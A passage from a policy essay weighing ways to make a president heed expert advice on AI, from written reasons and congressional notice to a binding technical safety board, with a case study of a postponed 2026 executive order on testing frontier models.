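An advisory rule can require someone to deliver a paper and the president to sign for it, but it can't make him think about it. Truman had the analysis of the hydrogen bomb and did not read it. The US Constitution lets the president demand written opinions from the heads of departments, but doesn't require him to ask for them. The president issues the memorandum that governs the National Security Council, so he can waive it. A law that required him to follow the advice would give the decision to unelected advisers.

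The remaining remedies are therefore meant to make advice harder to ignore. One is a duty to give reasons in writing. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to publish its reasons if it sets a national emissions limit at a different level from the one its expert committee recommended. Governments accepted the recommended level for each of the first six limits, although they were often slow to adopt policies to meet them. The duty may have helped, or ministers may have agreed with the committee anyway. A leader determined to ignore advice can also have an aide write the reasons afterwards.

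American law requires the president to sign a written finding that a covert operation is necessary and to inform the intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases a few congressional leaders. Congress tightened these rules in 1991, after the Iran–Contra affair, in which Ronald Reagan approved an arms shipment after it had taken place. A similar rule for AI could require a president who overrides a formal warning from the government's own testers to tell Congress within days. But members of Congress who are told in secret can't easily campaign against the decision, and a president might not give notice at all. Curlee reports that Congress received no advance notice of the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro.

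Notice works better when voters care about the subject. Kahn reports that in a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The institute had an interest in the result, but the margins are large.

Courts can remedy some secrecy. On 1 September 2026 Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asked a federal court to make the government quickly disclose the rules it now applies to frontier models. The freedom of information law covers the cyber director's office, the White House science office, Commerce and the Treasury, all of which are defendants. The law generally exempts the advice officials give before a decision, so even if the suit succeeded completely, the public would learn more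 about the rules than about the arguments behind them.

Judges can also strike down an agency's rule if the agency failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, which gives agencies a strong reason to answer objections. But the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the law behind this kind of review does not apply to the president, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from it. The Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic in June.

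The only reliable way to restrain a leader who won't listen is to take part of the decision away from him. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that stability in AI policy will have to come from Congress as long as a few phone calls can change the president's mind. Congress could require tests by law, and a president would then need new legislation to abolish them.

Hastings-Woodhouse goes further, proposing that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over the AGI project. Before each major step, such as training a new model or using it inside the project, the technical teams would have to show that the step was safe, and the board would have to approve it by more than a simple majority. If a dangerous release is ten times as bad as a needless delay, the jury theorem's figures imply that a board of five should require four votes.

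Such a board would decide only whether a step was technically safe and leave strategy to elected leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse admits there is no clear line between technical safety and strategy, because fear of a rival affects how much risk seems acceptable. The board's members might also share a mistaken assumption, and voters could not remove them even though they held a veto. If the president could dismiss them at will, the president would regain most of the power.

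### The order postponed on 21 May

Trump already had advisers with opposing views on 21 May 2026. An official quoted by TechCentral.ie said that Sacks wanted a more hands-off approach, Pete Hegseth wanted to go further, and Sean Cairncross was in the middle. The problem was that one side reached Trump at the last moment and the other had no chance to answer.

George's custodian would therefore have made the most difference. Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before its scheduled start, which left enough time to put Sacks, Bessent and Cairncross on one call. Someone could have read out the sentence in the draft that ruled out compulsory licensing, and told Trump of another official's claim that all the companies had promised to comply. Bessent could have cited those promises as evidence that the industry accepted the scheme, and Sacks could have replied that the scheme was hardly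 voluntary if no company felt free to refuse.

Written dissents would have helped somewhat, though Sacks could still have called Trump. According to The Decoder, the science adviser, the staff secretary (who manages the president's paperwork) and Cairncross had all briefed Sacks on the draft, and he had indicated that he could accept it. A deadline for written objections would either have brought out his complaints earlier in the week or shown Trump that he had made none. Written objections might also have covered practical questions that Axios reported, such as whether a company that gave the American government a model for 90 days could still let allied governments test it.

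The other remedies would have changed little or nothing that Trump heard that morning.

| Remedy | Why it would not have changed what he heard |
|---|---|
| Balanced committees | The calls came from individuals, and the science council had not yet met |
| Dissent channels and protection for advisers | No report suggests that the order's supporters kept quiet out of fear |
| Whistleblower laws | The dispute was about policy, not a danger that a company had hidden |
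| Fixed terms for testers | Nobody was disputing the testers' findings |
| Automatic reports | Trump already knew what Mythos could do |
| Written reasons | He would have given them afterwards, and such duties rarely cover a decision not to act |
| Notice to Congress | No law required the order, so there was nothing to report |
| Courts | A judge can't order a president to sign an executive order |

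Later events offer some evidence for the custodian. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that officials worked through the weekend of 30 and 31 May, ahead of a high-level White House meeting on Monday 1 June. Wiles and Bessent attended, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the 30-day window that night, and aides finished the text the next morning. After both sides had taken part in the same meeting, the president accepted a version that shortened the review but kept nearly everything else.

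By then, executives at several of the largest AI companies had also told the administration that models would only become more capable and that it could not put off an order forever, and Trump felt that enough of the industry supported 30 days. WIRED's account relies on unnamed officials and calls the order a victory for Wiles, who had worked to revive it and so was not the neutral manager George had in mind. No rule required her to hold the meeting, and Wiles's successor, Stephen Miller, does not have to bring both sides together before the president changes his mind again.
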